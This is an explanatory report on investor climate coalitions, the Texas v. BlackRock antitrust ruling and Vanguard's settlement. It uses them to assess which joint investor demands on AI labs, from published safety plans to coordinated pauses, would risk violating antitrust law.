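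BlackRock's decision to keep its international arm in the coalition is probably the best clue. CA100+ made the same requests of the same companies whether the member was in London or New York, so a firm that simply disliked its methods would have left altogether. BlackRock must have thought that membership was riskier in the United States. We can't tell from this whether it feared American courts or American politicians, and the two are hard to separate because the legal argument came mostly from politicians.

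Fear of losing state clients is a weaker explanation. The Texas Permanent School Fund announced its withdrawal from BlackRock only in March 2024, after BlackRock had stepped back from the coalition. BlackRock may have hoped to keep other states' business, but it also had clients who wanted it to stay. In June, CalSTRS, the Californian teachers' pension fund, and other asset owners with $4.6 trillion between them published a statement defending the coalition as an "effective and efficient" way to deal with climate risk (reproduced in Barnett, Jenkinson and Mastagni, 2024, *Investor statement in support of Climate Action 100+*).

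JPMorgan's explanation for leaving, that it had enough staff of its own, is believable but incomplete. A firm with a good stewardship team loses little by either leaving a coalition or staying in it, and CA100+ allowed some members to engage alone, so something else must have increased the drawbacks of membership.

Voting records suggest that most of these firms had never been very committed. Stewart and Meng, in *Climate Action 100+ Departures Put Proxy Voting in the Spotlight*, looked at how 60 large investors voted on the 20 shareholder resolutions that CA100+ flagged in 2023. The 50 members supported 76% of them on average, and the ten non-members 27%. The four firms in the table and Invesco averaged 45%, but they differed enormously:

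- BlackRock supported 10%.
- State Street supported no more than 25%.
- JPMorgan and Invesco each supported between 40% and 50%.
- PIMCO supported 95%.

Stewart and Meng concluded that there was no sign of collusion. Their figures are good evidence against an agreement to vote the same way, since BlackRock almost certainly wasn't following one. But investors who voted differently could still have agreed on what to ask companies for in meetings, which voting records don't cover.

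The managers most likely left because membership had become legally and politically risky in the United States and had never helped the largest of them much, since they can get a meeting with almost any chief executive on their own. Outsiders can't tell whether legal risk or political pressure mattered more, because the firms haven't published their legal advice.

### What happened to the other alliances

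The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) fared worse than CA100+. Its members had promised to achieve net zero portfolios by 2050, whereas CA100+ members had agreed to make requests of companies. BlackRock left NZAM in January 2025, and the following week the initiative suspended its activities and took its list of members off its website (Sierra Club's *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative to Suspend Activities, Launch Review* (2025)).

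That October, NZAM announced that it would no longer ask members to commit to the 2050 goal, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). It relaunched on 25 February 2026 with more than 250 managers, down from about 325 before the suspension. It also cut the actions in its commitment from ten to seven (Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, 2026). Members now set their own targets, and the commitment acknowledges that what they can do depends on their clients and on government policy. In a note carried by Mondaq, the law firm Ropes & Gray thought the changes would help avoid the impression of "one‑size‑fits‑all prescriptions", which can create antitrust risk.

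Few American managers came back. Several, including State Street, T. Rowe Price and Wellington, joined through their European businesses instead, according to ESG Dive and Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026). BlackRock had made the same arrangement with CA100+ two years earlier.

The six largest American banks all left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a similar group for lenders, in the weeks around the end of 2024. The alliance closed in October 2025, after its remaining members voted to replace it with a set of guidelines. A UN-run discussion forum had already replaced the insurers' alliance in 2024.

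CA100+ still publishes assessments of the companies on its list, and it announced an updated method in April 2026. It has also added a clause to its legal warnings under which "the participant's duties will prevail" if the handbook conflicts with a member's duties to its clients. The clause addresses almost exactly the objection BlackRock raised when it stepped back, but BlackRock's American business hasn't returned.

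### Does joint engagement work?

The largest study of the question, *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026), examines 31 PRI campaigns that began between 2007 and 2015. In these campaigns, 224 investment organisations approached 960 companies in 63 countries about subjects such as corruption, employee relations and carbon disclosure. The average campaign involved 26 investors and lasted about two years.

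PRI recorded results for 1,077 of these engagements. In many projects, consultants scored each company before and after the engagement, and PRI counted a higher score as a success. By these measures, 52.7% succeeded. In an earlier study of one investor's campaigns on environmental and social issues, Dimson and colleagues found success rates of 45.2% for joint engagements and 2.8% for those the investor undertook alone. Part of this gap may arise because investors find it easier to recruit partners for requests that a company is likely to accept.

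The new study's main finding is that having a lead investor raised the success rate by 23% to 31%, after allowing for differences between the companies and the investors. Fifteen of the projects had lead investors, as CA100+ does, and the other 16 gave every participant the same role. Lead investors did better when they came from the same country as the company. In the first two years, the shares of companies approached by groups with leaders had abnormal returns 4.7% a year higher than before the engagement.

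PRI decided which projects had leaders, so the investors didn't choose the structure to suit themselves. But PRI decided largely by date. No project before 2010 had a leader, and nearly all of those after mid-2012 did. Dimson and colleagues tested whether investors had simply improved with practice and thought it unlikely.

A success rate also doesn't show what the companies would have done anyway. *Can investor coalitions drive corporate climate action?* (Hastreiter, 2025) compared the companies CA100+ targeted with similar large polluters it hadn't approached, and measured whether the targeted companies improved more after the coalition began. It found no effect on their climate disclosure or carbon intensity (emissions per unit of output). They did set more ambitious climate targets for the medium and long term, but not for the short term. This effect came mainly from companies that investors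 had nominated, perhaps because those companies already looked likely to improve.

CA100+ members together owned an average of 4% of each target company in 2017 and 19.5% in 2023, but the companies in which they owned larger shares didn't respond more either.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look. PRI's projects often asked for a policy or a report, and a company can write one in a few months. CA100+ wanted heavy industry to emit less, which can require new factories. Other researchers have found that CA100+'s targets did reduce their carbon intensity, especially in countries with more climate laws, but Hastreiter argues that they used a poorer comparison group and left out emissions from suppliers and customers. (He works for a research centre that supplies data to CA100+, so he had no obvious reason to want a negative result.)

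Hastreiter's findings are awkward for the coalition's supporters, but they don't refute the claim that it is a cartel, because carbon intensity doesn't measure output or prices. If a coal company mines half as much coal in the same way, its carbon intensity stays the same, but its customers may pay more.

There is less evidence about what the exits changed. Nobody seems to have isolated their effect on support for flagged resolutions by comparing votes before and after. The effect was probably small, since BlackRock had opposed most of the resolutions while it was still a full member. Ceres' *North American investors are forging ahead on climate action, just more quietly* reports that most large investors in the region still work on climate risk. Ceres helps to run CA100+ and has an interest in saying so, but "more quietly" fairly describes firms that stay in an alliance only through a London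 office.

### What carries over to AI

Shared goals and written duties to pursue them caused the climate alliances the most trouble. NZAM gave up its common deadline to survive, and CA100+ lost its biggest members after it moved from asking for disclosure to asking for action. An AI coalition that announced a common limit on the size of new models, with a date for every lab to meet it, would repeat what the climate alliances found hardest to defend. Asking each lab to publish its own safety plan and report whether it had followed that plan would be safer, and is close to what NZAM now asks of its members.

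Whether to share an escalation plan is a harder choice. Labs can easily ignore an investor that has no plan for what to do when they refuse a request, but a shared written plan makes investors' independent decisions look like joint ones. Each member could keep its own plan, but the group would lose some influence.

Public grading of companies has lasted better, and CA100+ still publishes its assessments. A similar scorecard for AI labs would not require investors to agree on anything, although whoever ran it could still receive a subpoena.

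The exits also affect which investors to invite to a group on AI risk. *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 60 senior investors, concluded that asset managers will not take the lead and that asset owners, such as pension funds, must do so. But asset managers most often led PRI's projects, partly because leading helped them attract clients. Pension funds would have to hire people who understand AI or pay someone else to do the work.

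Investors acting together over AI risk might not need the big managers' shares, though. Outside shareholders can't outvote whoever controls the main AI labs, and Hastreiter found no sign that CA100+ achieved more at companies where its members owned larger stakes. If the same is true of AI, a dozen well-informed pension funds might achieve about as much as a coalition that included BlackRock, and they would be less likely to lose members holding a fifth of the group's assets in a day.

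## What did the court decide in Texas v. BlackRock?

In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas allowed 13 states to continue most of their antitrust case against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. He did not decide whether the three asset managers had broken the law, and no court has done so since. But he accepted an argument about shareholders that, as far as he knew, no court had considered before. He also relied on conduct that is routine among large investors, such as voting against directors and meeting executives.

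Judge Jeremy Kernodle was ruling on the defendants' motion to dismiss. In ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they make a violation plausible. Nobody testifies or presents evidence at this stage, and judges rarely grant these motions.

In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas's *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), almost everything about the managers' conduct is therefore an allegation. Judge Kernodle wrote that the states "may ultimately be unable to prove this claim".

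### What the states allege about coal

The complaint covers nine publicly traded coal producers, including Peabody Energy and Arch Resources. They mine nearly half of American coal, according to the FTC and Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest* (2025), a brief supporting the states. The three managers, mostly through funds they run for clients, together owned between 24.94% and 34.19% of each of seven producers, and 10.85% and 8.30% of the other two.

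The states allege that the managers used these holdings to get the companies to mine less. They point to two markets: thermal coal, which power stations burn, and a type of coal from the South Powder River Basin in Wyoming. The changes are from 2019 to 2022.

| Market | Price | Output of the publicly traded companies | Output of private producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Powder River Basin coal | Up 21.2% | Down 18.2% | Up 6.1% |
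| Thermal coal | Up 25.5% | Down 19.2% | No figure given |

A company facing competition normally tries to sell more when prices rise. The private producers did so, but the companies in which the managers held shares did not. This contrast is the best evidence in the complaint, although private mines may differ from the others in ways unrelated to ownership.

The managers replied that the states' starting year, 2019, was misleading. Coal output fell sharply in 2020, when lockdowns reduced the demand for electricity, and then partly recovered. Suppose the companies produced 100 units in 2019, 75 in 2020 and 82 in 2022. Their 2022 output would be 18% below the 2019 level but about 9% above the 2020 level. The states said that 2019 was the last normal year. The managers said that coal had been declining for decades, so nobody should expect output to return to its 2019 level.

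Kernodle left this dispute for later because it is a question of fact. The legal question is how much coal the companies would have mined if the managers had left them alone, and measuring from either starting year doesn't really answer it. Output could have risen after 2020 and still been lower than it would otherwise have been.

The judge did notice a gap in the managers' argument. They hadn't claimed that the coal companies were unable to mine as much in 2022 as in 2019, and a long decline in demand doesn't explain why prices rose so sharply. The managers will probably try to fill that gap. S&P Global (2025) found that wider economic and logistical forces appeared to have held back coal production. If demand recovered suddenly and mines and railways couldn't keep up, prices would have risen and output would have stayed low even if shareholders had done nothing.

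### Section 7: how the managers used their shares

The managers argued that Section 7 of the Clayton Act didn't reach small, passive stakes like theirs.

Kernodle relied on the du Pont case of 1957. The Supreme Court found that du Pont had used its 23% stake in General Motors to remain a major supplier, even though it never controlled the company. The stake gave du Pont more influence because the remaining shares were widely scattered. The managers' combined stakes exceeded 23% in seven of the coal companies, and they were generally among the largest shareholders. Kernodle concluded that the managers plausibly had enough influence to reduce competition, even without control.

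A weakness of the comparison is that Du Pont was one company with one stake, whereas Kernodle added together the stakes of three firms. BlackRock, the largest of them, owned at most 16% of any coal company, according to *Guilt by (Climate) Association* (Hanawalt and Fitch, 2026). Hanawalt and Fitch, who work on climate law at Columbia University, argue that the states struggle to show that any one manager caused harm and so have to rely on a conspiracy claim.

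The states' Section 7 theory is broader than that. They argue that an investor with minority stakes in rival firms can lessen competition "alone and in isolation". The phrase is quoted in SIFMA's *Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), a finance industry group's brief supporting the managers. Kernodle did not say whether a single stake of 10% or 15% would have been enough.

He then considered what the managers had allegedly done. BlackRock and State Street joined CA100+ in 2020, and all three joined NZAM in 2021. BlackRock publicly asked companies to set short-, medium- and long-term targets for cutting emissions. State Street announced that its ESG score for a company would soon be as important as the company's credit rating. BlackRock and State Street voted against or withheld votes from directors of several coal companies, while Vanguard met with the management of at least four.

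None of the explanations Kernodle quoted for these votes mentioned production. BlackRock, for example, complained that a company lacked "adequate climate risk disclosures". At a hearing in June 2025, Kernodle had wondered whether pressure for better disclosure was enough to keep the suit going, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The states got around this problem by alleging that a coal company has "no realistic path" to lower emissions except mining less coal. Kernodle had to accept this as true, and much of his reasoning depends on it.

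### Why the investment-only exemption failed

Of the exemption's two conditions, Kernodle considered only the second, that the holder must not use the stock to lessen competition or try to.

The managers argued that a minority shareholder "uses" its stock only when it does something drastic, such as demanding a board seat or threatening a takeover. Kernodle disagreed, because the statute covers use "by voting or otherwise". In his view, any deliberate use can count, including a meeting, if it substantially lessens competition or the investor is attempting to do so. By the hearing, the managers had accepted that even a passive investor could lose the exemption by how it used its shares.

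They also warned that this reading would "gut" the exemption, since every institutional investor votes and talks to companies. Kernodle answered that an investor who does these things without harming competition is still exempt. This is logical, but it makes the exemption much less useful, because to rely on it an investor must first win the argument about competition, and would then hardly need an exemption.

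Owning shares in competing companies is not illegal under this ruling. Economists disagree about whether common ownership by itself weakens competition, but the claim that Kernodle allowed requires the owner to have used the shares to weaken it.

### What the agencies count as ordinary investing

The FTC and Justice Department's brief is useful to other investors because it lists what the agencies say antitrust law permits: passive funds, advocacy for better corporate governance, and active investing that doesn't harm competition. Kernodle quoted their example of "typical asset manager behavior", which was "conferring with directors and management on best practices for governance structures and oversight processes".

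They contrasted this with pushing for "specific operational or strategic decisions that reduce a company's competitive intensity". By that standard, an investor can ask an AI lab's directors how they oversee catastrophic risk. Asking the lab to release new models less often is much closer to what is forbidden, because it concerns strategy and would probably make the lab compete less.

The agencies argued that a purchase isn't "solely" for investment if the buyer intends to influence the company's management significantly. Judge Kernodle didn't rule on this argument. If a court accepted it, a fund that bought shares in a lab to change the lab's safety policy might never qualify for the exemption. Even then, the fund would break the law only if its stake, or how it used that stake, threatened competition.

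The agencies also objected to investors who threaten, even implicitly, to vote against a company or sell its shares unless it competes less. Under this view, an investor could still sell because it thinks a company is badly run, but it would need to be careful about what it said beforehand.

The earlier cases that the agencies cited involved large stakes. In *United States v. Cleveland Trust* (1974), the Justice Department sued a bank that held 27% of one company and 14% of a competitor. The court dismissed the case as moot after one of the companies sold its competing business. In 2007 the FTC challenged two private equity firms that owned half of one company and wanted to buy 22.6% of its rival. A pension fund with 0.1% of an AI lab is in a very different position, unless a court adds its stake to those of the investors it works with.

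A later administration could withdraw the agencies' support for the suit. Politics probably affected how keen the agencies were to take part. The FTC's announcement included a statement that the managers had allegedly blocked coal production "in the name of climate change scaremongering".

### Section 1: did the managers agree?

The states' Section 1 claim requires an agreement, but they had no email or recorded call in which the managers agreed on a plan to reduce coal output. They argued instead that the managers' joining CA100+ and NZAM was direct proof of an agreement.

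Kernodle rejected that argument. He reasoned that a firm that joins such a group makes a commitment to the public, but not necessarily to the other members. The states had accepted that some members weren't part of the alleged conspiracy. This is probably the most reassuring part of the order for investor coalitions, because it means membership alone doesn't directly prove an illegal agreement.

The states therefore had to rely on circumstantial evidence. Similar behaviour alone is not enough, since firms can respond to the same events in the same way without agreeing to. For example, two petrol stations may both raise their prices when oil becomes more expensive. A plaintiff also needs plus factors, which are other facts that suggest an agreement.

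Kernodle pointed to the memberships, public statements, votes and meetings as the similar behaviour. BlackRock and Vanguard had joined NZAM on the same day, and State Street joined a few weeks later. He also found three "plus factors".

Kernodle found it reasonable to infer that the managers felt morally obliged to fight climate change, because they had all joined groups committed to doing so. They also had a financial motive, because they had billions of dollars in coal companies whose profits allegedly soared in 2022. He added that each manager was more likely to succeed if the other two took part. He also cited the allegation that the managers had agreed to press the companies for information about future output.

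"This is a close call," he wrote, before deciding that the states had done enough.

An AI coalition would have trouble avoiding the moral factor, because its members would join out of worry about catastrophe, and Kernodle treated a sincere shared concern as a motive to conspire. He also wrote that good intentions don't excuse an antitrust violation. His observation about strength in numbers applies to investor coalitions generally, since investors form them to gain influence.

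The managers objected that they hadn't behaved alike. Vanguard never joined CA100+, and the states didn't accuse it of voting against directors of the coal companies. The managers had joined and left the groups at different times, and BlackRock and State Street had voted differently on individual directors. Kernodle held that their actions had to be similar and have the same goal, but didn't have to be identical. A firm that knowingly joins a conspiracy is as liable as the one that planned it.

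So even wide differences in voting records, like those among CA100+'s members, might not get a case dismissed at the start, though they would help a defendant at trial.

The managers also compared the climate groups to trade associations, which don't become conspiracies just because competitors belong to them. In an earlier case, an oil industry association licensed its logo to manufacturers whose products met its quality standards. An appeals court found no automatic violation, because manufacturers could still sell products without the logo and customers could still buy them. Kernodle distinguished CA100+ and NZAM from the oil association because they asked their members for commitments and their goals threatened the whole coal industry rather than a few substandard products. A voluntary safety label for AI models would be more like the logo program.

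The agencies relied on *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) in their own Section 1 argument, according to Arnold & Porter's *Applicability of Antitrust Laws to ESG Initiatives* (2025). In that case, a cinema operator sent each of eight film distributors a letter naming all eight and asking them to impose the same restrictions on rival cinemas. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement from the way the distributors went along with the request. The agencies argued that when investors accept an invitation to join a common plan, that can likewise show an agreement between them. Kernodle cited the case for a narrower point, that conspirators don't have to act at the same time.

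The judge's reasoning leaves it unclear what separates an ordinary member of a coalition from a conspirator. He said explicitly that he wasn't suggesting the managers had reached an illegal agreement within CA100+ or NZAM. But he relied on the fact that they joined, made public statements and then voted or held meetings, which is roughly what the groups wanted from all their members. The three defendants stood out mainly because they owned so much of the coal industry.

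### Was it an unreasonable restraint?

If competing coal companies agree to mine less, the agreement is per se illegal. The states instead alleged that investors had agreed to press companies in another industry to mine less. The managers called this "the first of its kind", and the states didn't dispute that. Courts apply the per se rule only to kinds of agreement they know well, so Kernodle applied the rule of reason.

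This makes the case much harder for the states to win, because they will have to prove actual harm in the coal markets. For now, it was enough to allege that prices rose and output fell. Kernodle wrote "Perhaps. But perhaps not" in response to the managers' argument that coal would have declined anyway.

This ruling offers an AI coalition only limited reassurance, because it concerned an alleged agreement among investors alone. If investors helped several labs agree with each other to develop less, a court could decide that the labs had made an ordinary cartel agreement and that the investors had joined it.

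### Disclosure and fund marketing

In a separate Section 1 claim, the states alleged that the managers had agreed to press the coal companies to disclose information that would let each company work out how much coal its rivals planned to mine. According to the complaint, CA100+ members wanted companies to disclose how much thermal coal they planned to produce and the emissions customers would cause by burning it, which a competitor could use to estimate output.

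Companies that know each other's plans can hold back production without discussing it, because each can see that the others aren't about to sharply increase output. Courts judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, and they worry most about current and future figures. Kernodle allowed the information-exchange claim as well.

Asking a lab for disclosure can carry antitrust risk, depending on what the lab discloses. Its rivals can learn a good deal about how much it plans to sell from the date and size of its next training run, but little from the results of its safety tests.

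Kernodle also let Texas, Montana, Iowa and Nebraska pursue consumer protection claims against BlackRock, but dismissed one claim from Louisiana and two from Nebraska. BlackRock had told customers that certain funds did not follow an "ESG investment strategy", and then allegedly used those funds' shares to press companies on climate. BlackRock argued that "strategy" referred only to which shares the funds bought. Kernodle thought a reasonable customer might take the word to include voting and meetings with companies. A manager that joins a coalition on AI risk could face the same complaint if it tells customers that a fund does not pursue the coalition's aims.

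### Is cutting emissions the same as cutting output?

Hanawalt and Fitch argue that the states have confused cutting emissions with restricting output. A cartel restricts output by supplying less of something customers want, so that they have to pay more for it. Greenhouse gases are a harmful by-product that coal companies don't sell, so reducing them doesn't restrict the supply of anything.

Hanawalt and Fitch cite *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), a case about dentists who had restricted their own advertising. The Supreme Court reasoned that the relevant output was presumably dental services rather than advertising. Hanawalt and Fitch argue that, in the same way, the relevant output here is coal.

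They think promises of net zero emissions are the weakest evidence. A company can in principle meet such a promise by buying offsets, which means paying for emissions cuts elsewhere, and still mine as much coal as before. A rival therefore couldn't tell from the promise how much coal the company would produce.

Hanawalt and Fitch also accuse the states of misdescribing what the coalitions asked for. According to the complaint and Kernodle's order, NZAM expected its members to stop supporting coal companies that were expanding. In NZAM's document, this was one of five options, and another was to phase out coal investments with no fixed deadline. The complaint also described CA100+ as requiring cuts in coal production, but Hanawalt and Fitch found that the measures in question were two of 18 factors in a scoring system.

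The states answer that coal is a special case, and they can quote the other side in support. CA100+ wrote in a document on mining that under net zero "coal production declines towards zero". Vanguard wrote in 2021 that meeting the goals of the Paris Agreement "will require that companies reduce thermal coal production". The managers reply that they never signed up to CA100+'s statement and had always said they would make their own decisions.

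Hanawalt and Fitch point out that the states cite no authority for their claim that a coal company can cut emissions only by cutting production. Attorneys general from 12 of the 13 states had also praised President Trump's promotion of "clean coal", which seems inconsistent with that claim because it implies that coal can be made cleaner.

Who is right depends on which emissions the investors meant.

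A coal miner can capture the methane that leaks from its own mines and still sell the same amount of coal. But most of the emissions come from customers burning the coal, and a miner can't install equipment in power stations it doesn't own. The states' reading is fair if the managers wanted customers' emissions to fall, but not if they wanted only better reporting or cleaner mines.

The same distinction would matter for AI. A request to make a model less dangerous isn't a request to sell less of it, unless delaying or restricting the model is the only practical way to reduce the danger.

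Hanawalt and Fitch also argue that the states should face a higher standard of proof. Section 7 normally lets a court act against harm that is only probable, which makes sense for a merger that hasn't happened yet. But they think a claim that investors misused shares they already held should need evidence closer to what Section 1 requires. The agencies partly agreed, writing that such a claim "examines what has occurred". However, the exemption's wording also covers attempts, so the states may not have to show that the managers succeeded.

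Some conservatives instead warned that the suit could hurt the coal industry by forcing the managers to sell their shares or by encouraging lawsuits against the coal companies, according to S&P Global. The agencies tried to ease the fear of lawsuits by noting that the allegations, even if proven, wouldn't necessarily make the coal companies liable.

### What Vanguard agreed to

Vanguard settled on 25 February 2026. Under the *Settlement Agreement* (Missouri Attorney General's Office, 2026), it pays $29.5 million and the states drop their claims against it. Vanguard denies doing anything illegal and, according to the agreement, settled only to avoid the burden and expense of litigation.

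For five years, Vanguard must vote and talk to companies solely to further its investors' financial interests, which the agreement defines as the best long-term returns. In particular, it may not:

- try to direct a company's strategy or operations, or urge it to take any particular step to reduce carbon emissions;
- nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals or ask other shareholders for their votes;
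- sell shares, or threaten to, as a way of getting a company to do something;
- belong to an organisation that advocates specific output or emissions targets, or that requires its members to make climate commitments.

The agreement names NZAM, Ceres and CA100+ as examples of such organisations. Vanguard must also withdraw its American business from the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). At the start of every meeting, it must tell the company that its funds "have no intent to influence company strategy or operations", and that its support for a director doesn't depend on what the company does.

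Vanguard can still discuss corporate governance, how boards oversee risk, and SEC-required disclosure of material risks. It could therefore ask Anthropic's directors how they oversee catastrophic risk. It could probably also join an AI coalition that asked only for better oversight, though not one that advocated a specific limit on output.

These commitments cover shares in American companies held by the American funds that Vanguard manages itself, but not its foreign funds or the funds it hires other firms to manage. Vanguard also promised to try to offer investors a say in voting across at least half of those assets by June 2027. One option must be to vote as a company's management recommends.

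Vanguard gave up less in the settlement than this list suggests. It had already announced in November 2025 that its American business would leave the PRI, according to Fenwick's *Vanguard Settles Multi-State ESG Antitrust Lawsuit*. The company said the terms "reaffirm our longstanding practices", in a statement quoted in Cooley's *Vanguard Settles State Antitrust Suit By Committing to Remain Passive*. The $29.5 million payment is also modest for a firm that manages trillions of dollars and faced possible triple damages.

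The cooperation clause may matter more to the remaining defendants. Vanguard has to give the states emails and other documents from up to eight people, along with its available communications with the PRI, Ceres, NZAM and CA100+ from 2020 to 2024. It also has to make up to three current or former employees available for questioning under oath. Coalition members can't keep their discussions private if one of them can settle by handing over the records.

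Ropes & Gray's *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026) predicted that the settlement would have a limited practical effect on other managers, but warned that attorneys general might use its terms to press them for similar promises. Hanawalt and Fitch complained that the terms "largely duck the question" of whether belonging to a climate alliance harms competition. They are right, but a settlement doesn't have to resolve that question, and Vanguard had little reason to pay to litigate it.

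### Where the case stands

BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. BlackRock filed its formal answer in September 2025, blaming the fall in coal production on declining demand from power stations. The states filed a revised complaint in January 2026.

In March the two managers asked Kernodle to throw out the claims based on what people paid for electricity. Power companies buy the coal, and households buy the electricity, so the managers argue that any harm to households is too remote. They wrote that the chain between their investments and electricity bills "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties". Federal law generally reserves antitrust damages for direct buyers. The states replied in April that the Supreme Court's limits on damages don't defeat their claims.

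Judge Beckering accepted a similar argument in September when she dismissed Michigan's suit against the oil companies, but Kernodle doesn't have to follow her. If he did, he would dismiss only part of the case against the managers, though it could be the part with the largest damages.

The Climate Litigation Database listed no ruling on the motion in *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* as of September 2026. Discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, continues through 2027, according to Columbia Law School.

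Texas may not lead the case for that long. Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues (2026) reported in *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* that Nathan Johnson, the incoming attorney general, intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits. It isn't clear what he will do with this one. If the other states continue without Texas, an investor planning an AI coalition in 2027 will probably have to do so before any appeals court has considered Kernodle's reading of Section 7.

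## Which joint demands on AI labs would restrain competition?

Investors can probably jointly ask AI labs for published safety plans, better board oversight and outside testing without much antitrust risk. The risk grows once they ask the labs to develop or sell less, and it is greatest when one lab's promise depends on another's. No court has ruled on an investor demand about AI safety, so this ranking is a prediction based on cases about coal, toys and cinemas.

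Suppose six pension funds together own 14% of Lab A, 9% of Lab B and 11% of Lab C, which sell competing frontier models. The funds don't sell AI themselves. They agree on a request and put it to all three labs. The table lists six requests they might make, from the lowest antitrust risk to the highest.

| Request | Who agrees with whom | What it affects | Likely test | What a plaintiff would have to prove |
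|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The funds with each other | Information | Rule of reason | The framework helped the labs predict each other's output or prices |
| Give the board oversight of catastrophic risk | The funds with each other | How the lab makes decisions | Rule of reason | The change made the labs compete less |
| Admit outside evaluators | The funds with each other, and each lab with its evaluator | Information and quality | Rule of reason | Evaluators passed on commercial plans, or the funds shut out rival evaluators and harmed competition |
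| Spend a fixed share of computing power on safety | The funds with each other, and possibly the labs | Output, price and quality | Rule of reason, or per se if the labs agreed on the share | Customers got less or paid more; under the per se rule, only the labs' agreement |
| Delay any model that fails a test | The funds with each other, and each lab with the funds | Output and quality | Rule of reason, if each lab decides alone | The delays harmed competition, and any gain in quality didn't make up for it |
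| Pause if rivals pause | The labs with each other, through the funds | Output | Probably per se | The labs agreed |

In every row the funds have agreed on what to ask for, so they can't deny that they acted together and would have to argue that their agreement doesn't restrain competition. They could at least make that argument under the rule of reason, which Judge Kernodle applied in Texas v. BlackRock to investors who had allegedly agreed to press companies in another industry.

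Section 7 would also cover the funds' use of their shares. Their combined stakes are smaller than the 23% of General Motors that du Pont owned. But in the coal case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas didn't dismiss the claims about two companies in which the three managers together held only 8.30% and 10.85%, so the funds can't assume that 9% of Lab B is too small a stake to matter under Section 7.

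### Safety plans, board oversight and outside evaluators

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Publishing one is unlikely to raise the prices customers pay. As with the coal companies' climate disclosures, the danger is that rivals learn about future output. The funds can avoid this by saying that they don't want commercial plans, such as the dates of training runs.

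Jointly asking for board oversight is about as safe. The federal antitrust agencies have described talks about oversight processes as typical behaviour for an asset manager, and quarterly board briefings on catastrophic risk don't restrict what a lab can release.

Using outside evaluators requires more care because they may see models before release. An evaluator who works at all three labs will learn roughly when each plans to launch its next product, and must not tell the others. Rival labs can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's public models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks most such work would probably survive a lawsuit, but notes that a competitor with access to an unreleased model might infer sensitive information from it. An independent evaluator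 with a confidentiality agreement largely avoids this problem.

The funds should also avoid choosing the evaluator. If they insisted on one firm, its competitors might complain of a group boycott, an agreement between firms not to deal with a target. Singh makes a similar complaint about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to a powerful model so they could find and fix security flaws. The project excluded smaller cybersecurity firms, and Singh argues that members could secure their products before rivals could do the same. Her argument is untested, but it suggests that a group with a good safety purpose can still harm firms outside it.

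### Requests that match existing duties

The funds can strengthen their position by asking for things that labs must do anyway.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from January 2027 and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

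OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

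Matching a request to a legal duty helps the funds defend against an antitrust claim. A plaintiff has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the funds' letter, and if Illinois law would have forced Lab A to hire an auditor anyway, the letter changed little. The duty also explains why six funds asked for the same thing in the same month, which a court might otherwise treat as a sign of a wider plan.

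The accord is weaker support than the state laws because it is voluntary and a lab can abandon it. It doesn't exempt anyone from antitrust law either. But investors are in a better position when they ask a company to keep a promise it has already made than when they make a new demand.

This approach works for the three safest requests. It doesn't work for asking labs to devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety, or for asking one lab to stop because another has, since none of the state laws requires either. It sometimes works for asking a lab to delay a model that fails a test. If Lab A's own framework rules out releasing a model with a certain dangerous ability, California already requires Lab A to follow that framework, and the funds can ask it to do so.

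### A fixed share of computing power

Labs use the same chips to train models, serve customers and study safety. Suppose Lab A now uses 5% of its computing power for safety, Lab B 10% and Lab C 15%, and the funds ask all three for 20%. If the labs can't get more chips, Lab A will have about 16% less computing power for everything else, and Lab C about 6% less. The labs might then train smaller models, answer fewer queries or charge more.

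A plaintiff would still have to prove that this happened. Some safety work also makes a product better, for instance by stopping a model from inventing facts or deleting a customer's files, so a lab that spent more on it might sell more.

Asking every lab for the same figure is the riskiest part of the request. Labs compete partly through how they divide their computing power, and a shared figure would reduce that competition. If each lab knew that the others had accepted 20%, a court might find that they had agreed to limit the resources they put into their products.

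The funds could ask each lab to set its own figure and explain it to them in private. If the figure were published, a rival that knew Lab A's total computing power could estimate how much Lab A had left for new models. Letting each lab choose its figure loses some of the benefit of acting together, since Lab A could choose 6%.

### Delaying a model that fails a test

This request is the hardest to place because it depends on who writes the test and who decides what happens after a failure.

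In the safest version, the funds only ask Lab A to have a policy for testing and releasing its models, and to follow it. Lab A chooses its own test, applies it to its own models and decides alone whether to release one that fails. Fear of lawsuits or a scandal would give it a good reason to delay a model whatever Labs B and C do.

Courts look for evidence of that independence when they decide whether companies have secretly agreed. One plus factor suggesting an agreement is conduct that would hurt a company acting alone but help it if its rivals did the same. If a lab gave up billions in sales over a minor test failure in the same week as two competitors, it would need to explain why it would have done so alone.

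A common test written by the funds is riskier. The funds could compare it to the oil association's voluntary quality logo, but only if most models passed and labs could still release a failing model after explaining their reasons.

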